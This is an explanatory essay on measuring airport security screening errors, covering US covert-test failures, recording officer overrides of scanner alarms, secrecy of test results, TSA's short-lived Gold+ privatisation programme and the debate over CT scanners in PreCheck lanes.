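A test's difficulty affected the result much more than the officer's skill did. The quality control team rated the difficulty of most tests on a three-level scale. The researchers' statistical model estimates that, on one type of machine, an officer with an average projection score would find a gun in about 82 per cent of the easiest tests, 61 per cent of the middle ones and 35 per cent of the hardest. An airport's result therefore depends heavily on how difficult its testers make the tests.

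Covert tests are also too rare to judge individual officers, since those tested at this airport faced an average of two or three in four years. But unlike projection, which only tests how officers review images, covert tests can also cover bag searches and pat-downs.

### The American failures of 2015 and 2017

In 2015, ABC News revealed that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons or explosives through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. Defense Daily reported that the department's inspector general, John Roth, told Congress the result surprised neither his office nor TSA, whose own tests had shown similar failures.

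The inspector general's office tested checkpoints again in 2017. Fortune (2017), citing an ABC News source, reported a failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80 per cent. The office made eight classified recommendations.

A 95 per cent failure rate in 70 tests is too high to reasonably explain as bad luck, and it shows that something is badly wrong. If the tests were a random sample of possible tests, the true failure rate would be between about 88 and 99 per cent. But inspectors do not choose tests at random, so the result applies only to the methods, places and level of difficulty they chose. It does not mean that 95 per cent of all weapons get through, because most weapons are probably forgotten pocket knives and guns that nobody has tried to hide.

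The apparent improvement in 2017 is harder to interpret. If inspectors again ran 70 tests, a drop in the failure rate from 95 to 80 per cent would be too large to attribute to chance, but somewhat easier tests could produce it without any change at the checkpoints. Samples this small are also useless for ranking airports. If inspectors divide 70 tests equally among ten airports, an airport that catches half of all test items has a 23 per cent chance of catching at least five of its seven, and the same chance of catching two or fewer.

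None of the published accounts separates the machines' misses from the officers' mistakes. Defense Daily described the 2015 failures as failures in the use of body scanners. Either the machine raised no alarm or the officer searched and found nothing, and these faults need different remedies. For 2017, Fortune listed officers, equipment and procedures as causes without saying how much each contributed. HSToday gave the same three causes for the inspector general's covert tests of checked baggage, and the details are again secret. So Americans know that some tests went very badly, but not whether officers cleared true alarms.

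Later results are even scarcer. A classified GAO report from January 2019 examined TSA's own covert testing, but the public version omits the results. The inspector general's most recent known audit is also classified. During the early 2026 government shutdown, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that undercover tests had raised serious concerns about screening procedures. Among other things, investigators questioned whether a popular 2025 policy change was wise. Five months later, they were still waiting for a response.

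### A record of overrides

To find out how often officers wrongly clear alarms, an airport would have to record what happens after each one. Much of the information already passes through the machines, and officers could add the rest with a few taps on a screen.

| What to record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The alarm: machine, software version, place marked, strength | Which products and settings cause false alarms |
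| The officer's decision and the time taken | How often officers clear alarms, and whether they do so more when queues are long |
| The reason, chosen from a short list | Whether officers recognised the object or merely saw nothing suspicious |
| What a search found | How many alarms were true |
| The group affected, where travellers agree to say | Whether false alarms and searches fall more heavily on some people |

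Nobody opens a bag after an officer clears it, so the airport doesn't find out whether the officer missed a threat. An airport could search a random sample of cleared bags to learn how often officers overlook knives and other fairly common items, but this would almost never turn up a bomb. To measure how often officers wrongly clear bombs, the airport needs test items that set off the alarm.

Projection could supply many bombs with an alarm frame. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied projected about 150,000 threats every half-year. If a tenth of those had been framed bombs, and officers had dismissed one in eight, the airport could have estimated the dismissal rate to within about half a percentage point, far more precisely than the small San Francisco trial could. Each officer would see only about 35 framed bombs in that time, too few to estimate an individual's dismissal rate well.

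Recording which groups are affected is the most delicate part. Officers should not have to guess anyone's religion or gender, and many travellers would not want an agency to store this information. A voluntary survey of a random sample of travellers would intrude less, and would be more representative than discrimination complaints, which few people file.

The airport would also have to be careful about how it used the record. If managers punished officers for wrong clearances but ignored unnecessary searches, officers would soon stop clearing anything, and the airport would have automatic referral without having planned or budgeted for it.

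### Why the figures stay secret

An attacker who knew which items a checkpoint usually misses, or at which airports, would have a better chance of success. This is a strong reason to keep detailed hit rates and covert-test results secret. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the share of alarms that are false, or the share that officers clear across a whole country. Those figures would do little to help an attacker get a particular object through, especially if the agency publishes them a year or two late.

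Secrecy also protects agencies from embarrassment. TSA's own tests had revealed the problem before the inspector general's did, but knowing about it privately was evidently not enough to prompt major changes. According to Good Morning America, the 2015 report led the homeland security secretary to order such changes, including a new training academy.

The 2026 dispute suggests that secrecy can make it harder to fix the problems that tests find. The partisan news site AlterNet quotes a letter in which the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, asked the homeland security secretary to withdraw the part of a September 2025 memo that limited who could see the audit. Cuffari wrote that this would let his office work with TSA, which was responsible for any corrective action. The people who run the checkpoints need to see test results, though it makes sense to keep them from attackers.

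### Who would have checked the contractors?

Who measures errors became a more pressing question in May 2026, when TSA launched Gold+, a programme to let private companies run screening and manage the equipment. About 20 US airports already used contractors under the Screening Partnership Program, which dates from 2004. Those companies run the checkpoints under federal oversight and must follow TSA's procedures, according to TSA's *Screening Partnership Program*. They use machines that TSA provides. Michigan Public's *TSA's new 'Gold+' program looks to increase private security screening at airports* (2026) described handing over responsibility for equipment as a departure from that system.

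Supporters of private screening had a reasonable case. Federal purchasing is slow, as the decades-long timetable for CT shows, and a company might install better scanners sooner. Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *What to know about TSA Gold+*, reports that contractors kept paying their staff during the shutdown, when federal officers went unpaid and queues at some airports lasted hours. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that more than 80 per cent of Europe's commercial airports use private screening. Private screening might also improve oversight, because TSA now sets the standards, runs most checkpoints and tests itself, and an agency may find it easier to be strict with a contractor than with its own staff.

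The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the union for about 47,000 TSA officers, called privatisation a "major departure and step backwards" from the system Congress created after the September 2001 attacks. It argued that Gold+ would weaken security and threaten jobs, and in August it sued TSA for records of how the agency had developed the programme. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but its complaint about transparency was fair. Its comparison with 2001 is weaker. Jeff Price, an aviation security expert, told Ramirez Uribe that the main fault then was low federal standards.

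Aviation Week's *TSA Pushes Airports To Opt In To Privatized Security Screening* reports that TSA promised "outcome-based" measures and strong oversight, but as of late July had not explained how it would make sure that contractors met security standards. Such measures would matter a great deal because poor detection, unlike a long queue, can go unnoticed as long as nobody brings a bomb. *TSA Announces Gold+*, from the airport executives' association AAAE, reports that a contract could not cost more than federal screening. A company under that limit would gain from fewer alarms and quicker clearances, and only regular independent tests would show whether it was missing threats as a result.

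No airport ever switched to Gold+. TSA dropped it on 24 August 2026 in favour of an "evolved" Screening Partnership Program, which the agency had not defined when Vasile's *TSA Scraps 'Gold+'* (2026) reported the decision. A few hours earlier, Tampa, one of two airports that had confirmed opting in, had announced that it would keep its federal officers. In November the union AFGE was still campaigning for federal screening in *TSA's 25th Anniversary is Time to Renew Commitment to Federal Workers* (2026).

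The push towards contractors continued after the cancellation. TSA's budget request for 2027 would move all small airports (about 220, by the union's count) into the partnership programme and cut more than 4,000 federal positions. Errors are hardest to measure at small airports, because each would have only a handful of covert tests a year. TSA could get useful figures by pooling the results from all the airports that one company runs, and could require each company, by contract, to hand over its alarm and override records.

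### Too much screening, or too little?

Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist who helped design PreCheck, thinks TSA wastes effort on travellers it already knows. In *Bigger isn't always better when it comes to airport security*, Jacobson (2026) objects to putting CT scanners in PreCheck lanes. A CT scanner costs up to $800,000, compared with up to $65,000 for a flat-image machine. CT is also slower, and every bag it flags adds to the delay. Jacobson would keep the older machines for vetted travellers, reserve CT for travellers TSA knows least about, and spend some of the savings on free PreCheck membership.

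The rarity of real threats gives this argument some support. If vetted travellers are a tenth as likely as others to carry a bomb, the illustrative machine from earlier would raise 625,000 alarms in their lane for each bomb it detected, instead of 62,500.

Jacobson's case depends on the older machines' flat images being adequate for vetted travellers, which he presents as a question. Suppose officers and machines together find 80 per cent of bombs with CT and 50 per cent with flat images. Moving vetted travellers to flat images would then let through two and a half times as many of the bombs in their bags. Those travellers would still be a smaller risk than ordinary travellers screened with CT, unless attackers joined PreCheck because its lanes were weaker. Jacobson also wants undercover testing before TSA ends the limits on liquids.

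Other critics think that TSA has gone too far towards convenience. In CBS News' *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient* (2026), broadcast on the 25th anniversary of the September 2001 attacks, a former FAA special agent said that TSA was not focused enough on security, and that the attacks should never have happened because the government had known about the vulnerabilities. The inspector general's concerns about the 2025 policy change also suggest that TSA has gone too far.

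Jacobson and these critics could both be right, because one check may be unnecessary for some travellers while dropping another would make everyone less safe. To judge any change, TSA would need to run the same covert tests before and after it, at the same difficulty, and record separately which threats the machine missed and which the officer cleared.
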